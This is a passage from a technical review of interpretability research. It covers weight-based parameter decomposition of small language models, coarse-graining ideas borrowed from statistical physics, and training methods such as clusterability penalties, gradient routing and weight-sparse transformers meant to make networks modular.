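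### Results on a small language model

The decomposed model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and was trained on text from the Pile, a large public dataset. The decomposition started with 38,912 subcomponents across the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices, and about 10,000 remained in use after training. On average, the model needs 205 subcomponents at each token position, or about 2% of those in use.

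Keeping only the subcomponents with a causal importance above zero raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached that level after about 12% of its training, so much of its ability depends on contributions that the decomposition treats as unneeded. The subcomponents were fairly easy to interpret. In an intruder test, a language model sees several texts that activate a subcomponent and one that doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out. When the researchers ignored causal importances below 0.1, subcomponents scored about as well on this test as the features of ordinary transcoders.

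#### Functions spread over several heads

An attention head determines where to attend by comparing a query computed from the current token with keys computed from that token and earlier ones. The model stores the query weights of all the heads in a layer in one matrix and their key weights in another. A subcomponent of either matrix can therefore include weights from several heads.

In the second layer, the decomposition produced a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent that were active at nearly every position and interacted most strongly over short distances in several heads. One of these heads gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so researchers would usually call it a previous token head and treat it as the unit responsible for that attention. But removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them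 strongly, while removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect on attention to recent tokens.

This ablation shows that a functional unit can span architectural divisions such as heads. It is better evidence than the subcomponents' sizeable weights in every head, because the method does nothing to discourage weights from spreading across heads.

A second, more specialised example pairs a query subcomponent that responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" with a key subcomponent that responds to "it". Together they direct attention from the verb back to the pronoun, mainly in one head and less in another. The query subcomponent responds to most such verbs, but it is usually necessary only after words like "it", "there" and "here". The pair may also connect a verb with an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Another key subcomponent responds to "there", "here" and "it", so the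 two pairs' functions overlap and this part of the model does not divide cleanly into separate functions.

#### Feature splitting

Larger transcoders tend to replace one broad feature with several narrower ones, which is known as feature splitting. The number of units therefore depends on the size of the transcoder as well as on the model. Parameter decomposition should discourage splitting, because if several near-copies replaced one subcomponent, the masks would often switch on more than one of them, and their combined output would be too large.

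Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by giving the method half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently from the figure above). In transcoders, the number in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

They also measured how often a unit in a smaller decomposition had more than one match in a larger one, counting two units as a match if their output directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. When they compared a transcoder with about 4,000 features per layer to one eight times as large, 57.0% of features had more than one match. Only 2.7% of subcomponents did when they compared the smallest decomposition with the largest.

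The steady count is more convincing than the low percentage. Subcomponents from separate training runs often aren't similar enough to count as a match, which could also explain the low percentage.

#### Consistency across training runs

If a method finds the network's real mechanisms, running the method again from a different random starting point should produce much the same units. Bushnaq and colleagues took each unit from one run, found the most similar unit in another, and averaged the cosine similarities.

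| Units compared | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|
| Subcomponents, output direction U | 0.48 |
| Subcomponents, input direction V | 0.52 |
| Subcomponents, whole rank-one matrix | 0.28 |
| Transcoders trained on the model's final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the model's final output | 0.35 |
| Transcoders trained on each layer's output | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on each layer's output | 0.61 |

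Untrained subcomponents score about 0.13 for each direction and 0.01 for the whole matrix, so the agreement is far above chance. But ordinary transcoders, which learn to reproduce each layer's output, are much more consistent. Clustering helps little, as the groups score only 0.32.

The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, not a single correct one. That is possible, but it would weaken the claim that a particular subcomponent is *the* mechanism for something. A researcher who relies on a subcomponent should at least check that a second run of the decomposition finds one that does the same job.

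#### Transcoders under a different test

Consistency between runs doesn't guarantee that a substitute computes its output the way the network does. To compare the methods on equal terms, Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders to reproduce the model's final predictions. When transcoders replace all four MLP blocks, each one can receive either the input that layer would get in the original model or the input as altered by the errors of earlier transcoders. A substitute that computes the same function as the MLP block should do about equally well with either input.

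| Method | Rise in loss with original inputs | Rise in loss with earlier errors passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original inputs | as low as 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with errors passed on | 1.6–2.2 | as low as 0.32 |
| Parameter decomposition | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors under their training conditions, and they failed when those conditions changed. Cross-layer transcoders had the same problem. Parameter decomposition was less accurate than the best transcoders under matching conditions but stayed stable when they changed. Its masked matrices are made from the model's own weights and work with the model's nonlinear functions, which leaves less room for a computation that differs from the model's.

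This is a reason not to read too much into a low error score, especially for transcoders trained on the final output. Those trained one layer at a time held up better, but the loss still rose by 0.56–0.99 when all four transcoders replaced their MLP blocks together.

### Decomposing only what a task uses

Even for this small model, a full decomposition takes a lot of computation. Christensen and Smith had tried an approach that needed less, using only two sentences with GPT-2 small, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. They found 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing one or two of them made the correct sport much less likely in one sentence and had little effect on the other.

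*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) points out a weakness in decomposing weights using only a few isolated prompts. A few prompts use only some of a weight matrix's input directions. The subcomponents have to be correct along those directions but can take arbitrary values along the others, so removing a subcomponent may have unpredictable effects on different text.

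Their solution, published in July 2026, trains on both the chosen inputs and ordinary text. The leftover matrix Δ stays fully on for ordinary text and can do most of the computation there. On the chosen inputs, an adversarial search may remove any part of Δ, so the subcomponents have to be sufficient without it. The penalty for active subcomponents applies to both kinds of text, but Δ has no such penalty, so a mechanism that the chosen inputs don't need ends up in Δ.

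After testing the method on toy models, they used it on the 67-million-parameter model. One target was CSS, the code that controls the appearance of web pages. The CSS decomposition took about 7% as much computation as the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents. A model made only of these subcomponents stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, while the divergence on every other language tested was at least 2.

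They also decomposed a 12-layer transformer with 85 million parameters outside its vocabulary matrices, about the size of GPT-2 small, targeting only two lines of Python. The model had learned the programming convention of following "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". The method found 248 subcomponents, some specific to one completion and some shared. Removing the subcomponents specific to one completion erased that completion and left predictions on other text almost unchanged.

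The researchers then tested an edit that the training does not optimise for. They took two pairs of subcomponents, each with one member for numpy and one for pandas, and swapped the output directions within each pair. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", with very little effect elsewhere. They tried only these two pairs. Like a successful interchange intervention, the swap confirms a specific prediction about what each subcomponent reads and writes. But short memorised phrases are an easy case, and the researchers expect facts about the world to be harder.

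The pieces found this way depend on the chosen inputs. Decomposing the four-layer model on the two Python prompts gave 77 subcomponents, while the full decomposition uses 1,708 on the same prompts. Mechanisms that always act together on such narrow data can merge into one piece. Still, 69 of the 77 had a close match when the researchers decomposed the model for each prompt separately, and two runs from different starting points largely agreed.

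Redundant mechanisms are a greater concern. If either of two mechanisms can produce the right answer, the penalty for active subcomponents favours keeping one and treating the other as unneeded. Vigouroux and Sharkey confirmed this in a toy model trained to copy a token in two separate attention layers. They also found preliminary signs of missing mechanisms in the CSS decomposition, but not in the one for numpy and pandas. Someone trying to erase a fact could therefore remove every subcomponent the method found for it and still leave a working copy in the model, much as GPT-2's backup heads take over when its name movers are missing.

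### Evidence from larger models

The models in these studies are tiny by current standards. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tried adversarial decomposition on one weight matrix from each of three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and compared it with their own method. The table shows how often a language model picked out the intruder, and how precisely removing subcomponents changed a chosen feature. Removing random subcomponents gives a precision of 1.

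| Test | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder test, adversarial decomposition | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Intruder test, Cao and colleagues' method | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Guessing | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Precision of edits, adversarial decomposition | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Precision of edits, Cao and colleagues' method | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

In the two larger models, the subcomponents from adversarial decomposition were barely more interpretable than chance. Cao and colleagues think this is because the training signal comes mainly from the model's final output and has to pass back through many layers. Their alternative trains subcomponents to reproduce the output of the weight matrix being decomposed. It trains a sparse autoencoder at the same time and uses each of its features as the switch for one subcomponent, so the feature indicates when that subcomponent is active.

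The comparison comes from the developers of a rival method and covers only three matrices. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, adversarial decomposition also needs extensive tuning for each new model. It may therefore still work at this scale, but there is no comparable evidence that it does.

Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small and looked for the circuit that identifies the indirect object. To group subcomponents, they linked two if they were active together and the first wrote in a direction that the second read. The links led from a duplicate token head and an induction head to an S-inhibition head, as in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Removing one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent from the S-inhibition head's weights largely suppressed its characteristic attention pattern, so a small part of the head seems to produce that pattern.

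Cao and colleagues' method works at a larger scale, but it omits the training terms that make subcomponents add up to the original weights and remain independently removable, because these terms had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. Without them, nothing in the training ensures that explanations of separate inputs can be combined.

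## Coarse-graining methods from statistical physics and information theory

Physicists often make accurate predictions about systems with too many parts to track individually. They do this by coarse-graining, which means replacing a detailed description with one that has fewer variables. In some systems, they can calculate in advance which details they can safely drop. Interpretability researchers usually have to test this afterwards by ablating components or swapping their activations, so several groups are trying to adapt the physicists' methods to neural networks.

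### Replacing a block of spins with one spin

A simple model of a magnet is a long row of atoms, each with a spin that points up (+1) or down (−1). Neighbouring spins tend to agree. Let t be the correlation between two neighbours, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always agree. Spins n places apart then have a correlation of tⁿ. If t is 0.9, spins three places apart have a correlation of 0.9³, or about 0.73.

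Now divide the row into blocks of three and keep only the middle spin of each block. The neighbours in this shorter row were three places apart in the original, so their correlation is

t′ = t³

The shorter row is the same kind of system with a different value of t, and it gives exactly the same probabilities for the remaining spins. Repeating the step lowers the correlation between neighboring spins from 0.73 to 0.39 and then to 0.06, so spins 27 places apart in the original row are almost independent.

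Much of the original detail does not affect the coarse description. Suppose the correlations between successive neighbours repeat the values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 along one row, and 0.75, 0.8 and 0.6 along another. Both sets multiply to 0.36, so the two rows have the same coarse description, and predicting the block spins requires only this product. The separate values are unnecessary because each spin interacts only with its neighbours, so once two successive block spins are known, the spins between them give no further information about the rest of the row.

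Renormalisation means repeatedly coarse-graining a system and rescaling it so that it can be compared with the original. Properties that grow in importance with each step are called relevant, and those that fade are called irrelevant. Materials that differ only in irrelevant properties behave alike at large scales.

Some ways of dropping spins work less well. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of spins on a flat grid. Removing some of them gives an exact description of the rest, but distant spins interact directly in that description. Deleting these long-range interactions makes the description simple again, but its predictions are no longer exact.

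### Choosing neurons by mapping entropy

*Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (Mele, Castagna and colleagues, 2026) applies a method developed for simplifying models of large biological molecules. The method searches for the subset of a layer's neurons that best preserves the statistics of the whole layer.

The researchers run a network on a dataset and record only whether each neuron's activation is positive or negative. Each input therefore produces a pattern φ of plus and minus signs, and p(φ) is how often that pattern occurs. If they keep only some of the neurons, several full patterns become indistinguishable. They then try to reconstruct the original frequencies by dividing the frequency of each reduced pattern equally among the full patterns that match it. The mapping entropy is the KL divergence between the original frequencies and the reconstructed ones, p̄(φ):

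S = Σ p(φ) log [p(φ) / p̄(φ)]

The table shows an example with two neurons, A and B, of which only one can be kept.

| Signs of A and B | Original frequency | Reconstructed from A | Reconstructed from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + | 40% | 40% | 25% |
| + − | 40% | 40% | 25% |
| − + | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| − − | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Mapping entropy | – | 0 bits | 0.28 bits |

The method would keep A and drop B. But B is not redundant, because it is positive half the time whatever A does, so its sign can't be inferred from A. Dropping B doesn't increase the mapping entropy only because the reconstruction assumes an even split between positive and negative, which happens to be right for B. A low mapping entropy therefore means that the kept neurons reproduce how often each pattern occurs, but they may not preserve everything the layer represents about the input.

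Mele and colleagues could check every subset of a layer with 10 neurons. A layer of 30 neurons has about 155 million subsets of 15, so for larger layers they used simulated annealing, which changes a subset at random and accepts worse subsets less often as the search continues.

#### What the method selected

All the networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 30 neurons. In one experiment, a "student" network learned to imitate a smaller "teacher", and its neurons became near-copies of the teacher's. When the researchers instead built students from exact copies of the teacher's neurons, the method picked one copy of each, selecting 2 of 10 neurons in one network and 5 of 25 in another.

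The trained students' copies were slightly imperfect, and the method needed 4 and 15 neurons before its selection covered the teacher's neurons evenly. In a hand-built student with somewhat larger imperfections, the best pair was two copies of the same teacher neuron and no copy of the other. Mele and colleagues explain that mapping entropy depends on statistical differences between neurons, not on whether they do the same job. This is a drawback for finding functional units, since near-copies that do the same job are the most obvious candidates for merging.

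In another experiment, a network with 30 hidden neurons learned to distinguish smoother signals from rougher ones. Half of its neurons came to respond to a small part of the signal and half to a wave-like pattern across it, and either half could do the task alone. The method usually drew nearly all of a subset's neurons from one half. By the end of training, it chose the local neurons for very small subsets and the wave-like ones for subsets of about 10 or more. The method therefore found a real division in the network, although the researchers already knew about it from the neurons' weights.

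They then removed all the unselected neurons and measured accuracy on this task and on telling handwritten 1s from 7s. The selected subsets usually did better than most random subsets of the same size, especially when few neurons remained. The advantage on the digits was clearest with 3 to 12 of the 30 neurons, while the advantage on the signals had disappeared by the time 22 neurons were kept. Random subsets were the only baseline. They left tests on transformers and comparisons with methods based on weights or gradients to future work.

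Mapping entropy selects neurons without merging them or assigning them functions, so someone would still have to group and explain the ones it keeps. The magnet calculation also keeps some spins and drops the rest, but then computes a new correlation that accounts for the missing spins. Mele and colleagues made no comparable change to the connections of the remaining neurons. On the signal task, they readjusted only one constant in the output, and without that adjustment accuracy would have been close to chance.

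### The proposal for scale-aware interpretability

Greenspan and colleagues want to adapt renormalisation to neural networks. A researcher would start with a set of features, an ordering of them from fine to coarse, and a behaviour to preserve within a stated margin of error. The procedure would return a shorter list of features, ranked by how much they matter to that behaviour, and a limit on how much the omitted features could affect it.

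The ordering has to reflect a scale that is natural for the network. In a language model, one candidate is how much text a feature depends on, since grammar can change from word to word while a topic lasts for pages. The size of a sparse autoencoder is not a natural scale, because the researcher chooses it, and the resulting features may be finer or coarser than anything the network distinguishes.

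Which features matter depends on the scale and the behaviour. A feature for plural nouns might be essential for choosing the next verb but make no difference to the topic of the next paragraph.

The limit on ignored detail is the most ambitious part. Greenspan and colleagues want to prove that, once the coarse features are fixed, no change confined to the ignored part of the network can alter the chosen behaviour by more than some small amount ε. Such a limit would cover even rare cases, but it is demanding. Bushnaq and colleagues could make a small language model's predictions unrecognisable by searching for harmful ways to remove the weight subcomponents that their decomposition had labelled unneeded.

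#### What researchers have derived or tested

The proposal builds on mathematical results, most of them about simplified networks. Greenspan and colleagues describe work by Howard and colleagues on the limit of very wide networks, where learning amounts to fitting a weighted sum of fixed patterns. Some patterns are too weak to learn from the available data. Howard and colleagues removed these patterns in stages and showed that their combined effect is the same as adding noise to the data. The resulting theory predicts how error falls as the amount of data grows, for many real datasets.

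*Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025) extends the approach to trained networks. It averages over the directions in which a network's activations and outputs vary least, then rescales what remains. This makes it possible to define relevant and irrelevant changes to the network. *Interpreting FCDNNs via RG on Exponential Family* (2026) sets up a correspondence between training and renormalisation, and proves that, under this correspondence, a network extracts the same large-scale features as renormalisation would. It leaves explicit formulas for those features to future work. Another group has used related ideas to prune a toy autoencoder.

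In 2014, Mehta and Schwab argued that restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network, perform a form of renormalisation. Later work found that, without further assumptions, these networks don't always learn the large-scale features that physicists look for, which is a reason for caution.

None of this work has produced a set of labelled functional units for a language model or proved a limit on how much effect the omitted parts can have. Greenspan and colleagues call for two main products, a toy model of how features combine across scales and a general tool for real networks, but neither has been built yet.

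### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, propose a different test of a good summary. They ask when two observers who make the same predictions, but think in different concepts, can be sure of translating a concept from one to the other. Their answer is a variable that meets two conditions with respect to two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂:

- Mediation: once the variable is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
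- Redundancy: the variable can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. For example, suppose two envelopes are always the same colour, which may be red, blue or green, and each contains its own random number. X₁ is the colour and number of the first envelope, and X₂ is the colour and number of the second.

| Possible summary | Mediation | Redundancy |
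|---|---|---|
| The colour | Yes | Yes |
| The colour and the first number | Yes | No, the second envelope doesn't reveal the first number |
| Whether the colour is red | No, if it isn't red, both are still blue or both green | Yes |

Only the colour contains everything the envelopes have in common and nothing else. Wentworth and Lorell prove that any variable that mediates between the two parts determines any variable that is redundant across them, because all the information the parts share has to pass through the mediator. An observer who uses a natural latent can therefore be sure that it is a function of whatever mediating variable the other observer uses.

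The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000, with every bias equally likely beforehand. The second batch almost determines the first batch's majority (heads or tails), leaving an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The coin's bias mediates exactly between the batches, so the theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most twice that uncertainty about the majority, or about 0.12 bits.

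However, the guarantee still requires the two observers to agree exactly in their predictions. In an online discussion of *Natural Latents*, the researchers acknowledge that they have no such guarantee for approximate agreement. This matters for interpretability because a simplified description of a network rarely predicts its behavior exactly.

In a network, X₁ and X₂ could be two groups of neurons, and the natural latent could be a value that both groups represent. Finding such a latent would give a principled reason to describe the groups by one variable, but an intervention would still be needed to show that the network uses that variable. For example, in the earlier network that adds three numbers, a + b could be a natural latent of the used and unused sets of neurons, although only the used set affects the answer.

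*Natural Latents* includes no experiments on trained networks. Around the start of 2024, its authors spent three to four months trying to edit images through natural latents inside an image generator, but the edits did not work well. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, John Wentworth (2025) says that their main focus has since shifted and that how a network represents the structure of its environment remains an open question.

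### The problem of distance

In a row of spins, neighbors obviously belong in the same block, but the neurons in a layer have no such order. Shuffling them along with their connections would not change the network's outputs. Each neuron's contribution to the residual stream is also available to every later layer, and attention can connect tokens thousands of positions apart. Dropping spins was safe because their influence faded with distance, which may not be true of an ignored neuron.

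Greenspan and colleagues recognise this problem, warning that if researchers choose a notion of distance that doesn't match how the network's parts interact, the coarse description could be hard to interpret and the hoped-for guarantees could fail. They say the distance could be non-physical, such as the number of tokens between two words or how differently the network treats two inputs. They think experiments are needed to find the right one.

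They also argue that many different ways of coarse-graining a physical system lead to the same large-scale theory. For example, one model of a magnet can be written in two sets of variables, and a procedure that combines only nearby variables in one set combines distant ones in the other. The large-scale behaviour is the same either way. In some systems, physicists have confirmed by measurement that small details don't affect the large-scale behaviour, but they haven't been able to prove it.

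In 2018, Koch-Janusz and Ringel introduced a method that coarse-grains a system by summarising each region with the variable that carries the most information about its distant surroundings, ignoring a buffer zone in between. The method originally applied to regular materials, but later work extended it to irregular networks, where distance can be measured along the links. Greenspan and colleagues suggest applying similar methods to graphs of a neural network's activations.

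These arguments make the approach plausible, but coarse-graining in physics is forgiving when the system has a simple large-scale theory, and nobody knows whether language models have one. Greenspan and colleagues cite the many directions in which activations hardly vary as evidence that trained networks ignore fine detail. But a direction in which activations hardly vary on ordinary text may still be decisive on a rare input. Similarly, in physics, a property can fade under coarse-graining but still affect large-scale behaviour. Greenspan and colleagues list this danger among the ways their approach could fail. They expect to establish guarantees in toy models first and accept that these may weaken in real networks.

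## Training networks so that they divide into modules

Since a trained network has no obvious boundaries between groups of neurons, some researchers try to make networks divide into modules during training.

A network has structural modularity if its components form groups with strong connections inside each group and weak or few connections between groups. It has functional modularity if its components form groups that each do one job. Training can produce either without the other.

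### How modular ordinary networks are

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, measured structural modularity by treating a network as a graph. Each neuron is a node, and the size of the weight between two neurons, ignoring its sign, is the strength of their edge. An algorithm divides the neurons into clusters, and the normalised cut measures how much of each cluster's edge strength leads outside it:

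n-cut = Σ W(X, rest) / vol(X)

The sum runs over all clusters. W(X, rest) is the total strength of the edges leaving cluster X, and vol(X) is that total plus twice the strength of the edges inside X. If the edges inside a cluster add up to 4 and those leaving it add up to 2, its volume is 10 and it contributes 0.2 to the sum. A lower n-cut means a more clusterable network. Filan and colleagues used 12 clusters. If those clusters had equal volume and each one's edges were spread evenly over all 12, the n-cut would be 11.

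Their small fully connected networks started at 10.2–10.4, and training usually lowered the figure. A few large weights can lower it by chance, so the researchers also compared each network with 50 copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, were typically more clusterable than their shuffled copies, as were several large image classifiers. However, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), a forerunner of the study, describes trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

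Filan and colleagues also tested whether a task with separable parts produces separable networks. They placed two small images side by side and trained networks to give the last digit of the sum of their class numbers. A sensible approach is to process each image separately and combine the results at the end. Relative to their shuffled copies, these networks were more clusterable than networks trained on pairs of images from the same class, but their n-cuts were no lower than those of the same-class networks.

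In a transformer, most components have no direct weights between them because they communicate through the residual stream. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, therefore measured how well the directions one component writes to match those another reads from:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

W is the writer's output matrix, R is the reader's input matrix, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For two neurons, C is the absolute cosine similarity of their directions. In seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, 70–89% of pairs of attention heads had C values at least two standard deviations from the value expected for random directions. Some pairs were unusually well matched, while others had almost no overlap in their directions.

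Wang then kept the strongest 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections between heads in GPT-2 small and divided the heads into five communities. One community had 30 heads, including all five of the model's induction heads, which help it copy earlier text. Wang measured copying by how much better the model predicts a random sequence the second time it appears. Fixing the 30 heads' outputs at their averages removed 94.7% of this improvement, compared with 1.9% for typical random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. Fixing only the five induction heads' outputs removed 60.8%.

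This group, found from the weights alone, corresponded to a function and included helpers that tests of individual heads had missed. But Wang chose this community because its function was already known, and did not run the same test on the other four. Each community also spans at least eight of the model's 12 layers, so layers are a poor guide to where the modules are.

### Penalising connections between clusters

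Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, used a simpler measure that training can increase directly. For a weight matrix W whose input and output neurons have been divided into clusters, it is

C = (sum of squared weights within clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

If the two weights within clusters are both 3 and the two between clusters are both 1, C is 18/20, or 0.9. An arbitrary division into k clusters has a C of about 1/k. When the researchers divided an ordinary image classifier into two clusters, the best division they found had a C of only 0.6, compared with 0.5 for an arbitrary one. They report similar results for the language model Pythia-70M.

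They then trained networks to minimise

L = prediction error − λC

where λ sets how much clusterability counts. They divided the neurons into four equal clusters arbitrarily before training, because starting from a better division gave no lasting benefit. A one-layer transformer learned to do modular addition (such as adding hours on a clock) perfectly, even with every matrix completely divided. For GPT-2 and Pythia, the researchers fine-tuned existing models and applied the penalty only to the MLP matrices, so attention could still mix information from different clusters.

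To find out what each cluster did, they switched off all the others, then that cluster alone. In an image classifier, one cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks. But clusters in a classifier trained without the penalty also specialised in particular classes, so the penalty had not caused the specialisation. In GPT-2 and Pythia, a single cluster usually could not make a correct prediction alone, with or without the penalty. In a Gemma model fine-tuned on chemistry, clusters hardly specialised in different kinds of problem, and the version without the penalty performed better.

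The penalty made circuits in the image classifier smaller, so a researcher has fewer components to search. This is useful even if the clusters have no clear functions.

*Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) introduced an earlier method, which gives neurons positions in space and penalises long connections. It produced visible modules in networks for many simple tasks, such as computing formulas. A person can check these modules against the known structure of the task, which is rarely possible for a language model.

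### Why few connections do not guarantee one job

Suppose a network has two halves with no connections between them, and its output is the average of theirs. Each half could learn the whole task, in which case neither would have a distinct function, even though the network would be perfectly modular by any measure of its connections.

Sparse connections between modules do not guarantee that the modules will specialise, because a single connection can carry a number that summarises everything one module has computed. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) tested this in networks built from two subnetworks. Functional specialisation increased with structural modularity, but a network with moderately high structural modularity could still have almost no specialisation. Only extremely sparse connections between the subnetworks ensured specialisation.

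Functional modularity can also exist without separate groups of neurons. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for double dissociations, which neuroscientists use as evidence that two functions are separable. In a double dissociation, removing one part impairs only the first function and removing another impairs only the second. They trained small recurrent networks on 11 tasks and tried to separate two of them, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli was stronger. The table shows how clear the dissociation was in networks with two types of neuron, on a scale where 0 means no dissociation.

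| Parts removed | Softplus neurons | Tanh neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sets of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces found by a more general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

An analysis of single neurons would have missed the division in the tanh networks, because every useful set of neurons took part in both tasks.

Saha and colleagues also trained linear maps to separate grammar from meaning in language models with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They used pairs of sentences with the same meaning but different wording, and pairs with the same grammatical pattern but different words. On new sentences, one of the resulting subspaces was better for matching grammar and the other for matching meaning. They did not test how removing either subspace would change the language models' behaviour, so the results show that the two kinds of information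 can be separated, but not that the models process them separately.

### Giving chosen components a job

If reducing connections doesn't produce the desired functions, a researcher can specify them directly during training. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced interchange intervention training, which uses the test for causal abstraction as a training signal. The researcher writes a high-level model and chooses which neurons should represent each of its variables. Training then penalises the network whenever its answer after an interchange intervention differs from the high-level model's.

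For example, a researcher might want a chosen group of neurons in the network that adds a, b and c to hold a + b. If the network outputs 14 after a swap that should give 12, training changes the weights to bring the output closer to 12. Distributed alignment search, by contrast, leaves the weights unchanged.

Language models process text as tokens rather than letters. *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training* (2022) uses interchange intervention training to build representations of characters into them, for tasks such as reversing a word and correcting spelling. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses the same method to build a causal model of blood glucose into a network that predicts glucose levels for people with type 1 diabetes. The paper notes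 that the results can depend on which parts of the network the researcher assigns to which variables in the causal model.

If the penalty is zero for every possible swap, the high-level model is guaranteed to be a causal abstraction of the network. But training covers only some swaps, so the network still needs testing on others. A more basic limitation is that someone has to write the algorithm first, which is feasible for spelling or arithmetic but not for most of what a language model does.

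Gradient routing requires less advance knowledge. The developer chooses which parts of the network may learn from which data, without specifying what they should compute. During training, gradients pass backwards through the network and determine how each weight changes. *Gradient Routing* (2024) multiplies them by a number α that can differ for each training example and each connection in the computation:

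routed gradient = α × ordinary gradient

The gradient passes normally when α is 1 and stops there when α is 0. A developer could confine what the network learns from chemistry texts to a chosen set of neurons by blocking the gradients from those texts everywhere else. The network still calculates its output on each text as usual, so only the learning changes. Deleting the chosen neurons should then remove what the network learned from the chemistry texts, so developers might use this method to make a dangerous ability removable.

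Routing therefore gives good control over where the network learns from labelled data, but less control over what the chosen neurons end up doing. They may also learn other things from ordinary text, and other neurons may learn some chemistry from unlabelled texts. A developer still has to delete the module and test both chemistry and unrelated abilities.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced nearly all the weights to be zero, without choosing any modules or functions themselves. This leaves each neuron with few connections, which makes it harder to spread one concept over many neurons.

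They trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the share they kept. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then chose 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to end a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it while all other components were fixed at their average activations.

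The circuits in the sparse model had, on average, about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicted code about equally well. The sparse model's circuits were also necessary, since removing them severely impaired performance on the tasks.

In the circuit for quotation marks, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. An attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark, then copies its type to the end of the string. The entire circuit has nine connections, but its main components have 41 in all, so most of their connections lead to parts of the network that this task doesn't use.

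Another circuit counts how deeply a Python list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model leave the outer list unclosed. Both the complete sparse model and dense models of similar ability made this mistake. This is strong evidence for the description of the circuit, because the failure was surprising and occurred on inputs that the researchers had not used to find the circuit.

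A July 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger share than in the dense model Pythia-70M. But one weight can contribute differently to several circuits, so researchers would still need to group the explained weights.

#### Linking sparse models to dense ones

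Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. The researchers also found it hard to scale the sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", small maps that translate activations between the two models before each attention and MLP block. During training, they also ran mixtures of the two models, in which activations cross a bridge partway through, and penalised any difference between the mixtures' predictions and the dense model's.

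To test the bridges, Gao and colleagues changed a single value in the sparse model from "double quotation mark" to "single quotation mark" and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A similar change, from a line of code that ends in a new line to one that needs a colon, had a weaker effect. These two examples show that a sparse model can be used to find useful directions in a dense model, but the two models may still use different circuits, since different computations can respond to the same change in the same way.

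### Whether each expert has one function

Mixture-of-experts models are a good test case because they already have modules. These are the experts that the router chooses from, and experts in the same layer have no connections to one another. Developers use this design to save computation, not to make models easier to understand, but sparse routing could encourage each expert to specialise.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX code. For each expert, they gave a language model the 20 texts on which the expert contributed most to the residual stream and asked it to describe the expert's function. Another language model then used the description to decide which of 20 texts activated the expert. Ten of them did, so answering yes to all 20 would give an F1 score of 0.67, where 1 is perfect.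 Most descriptions scored above 0.8.

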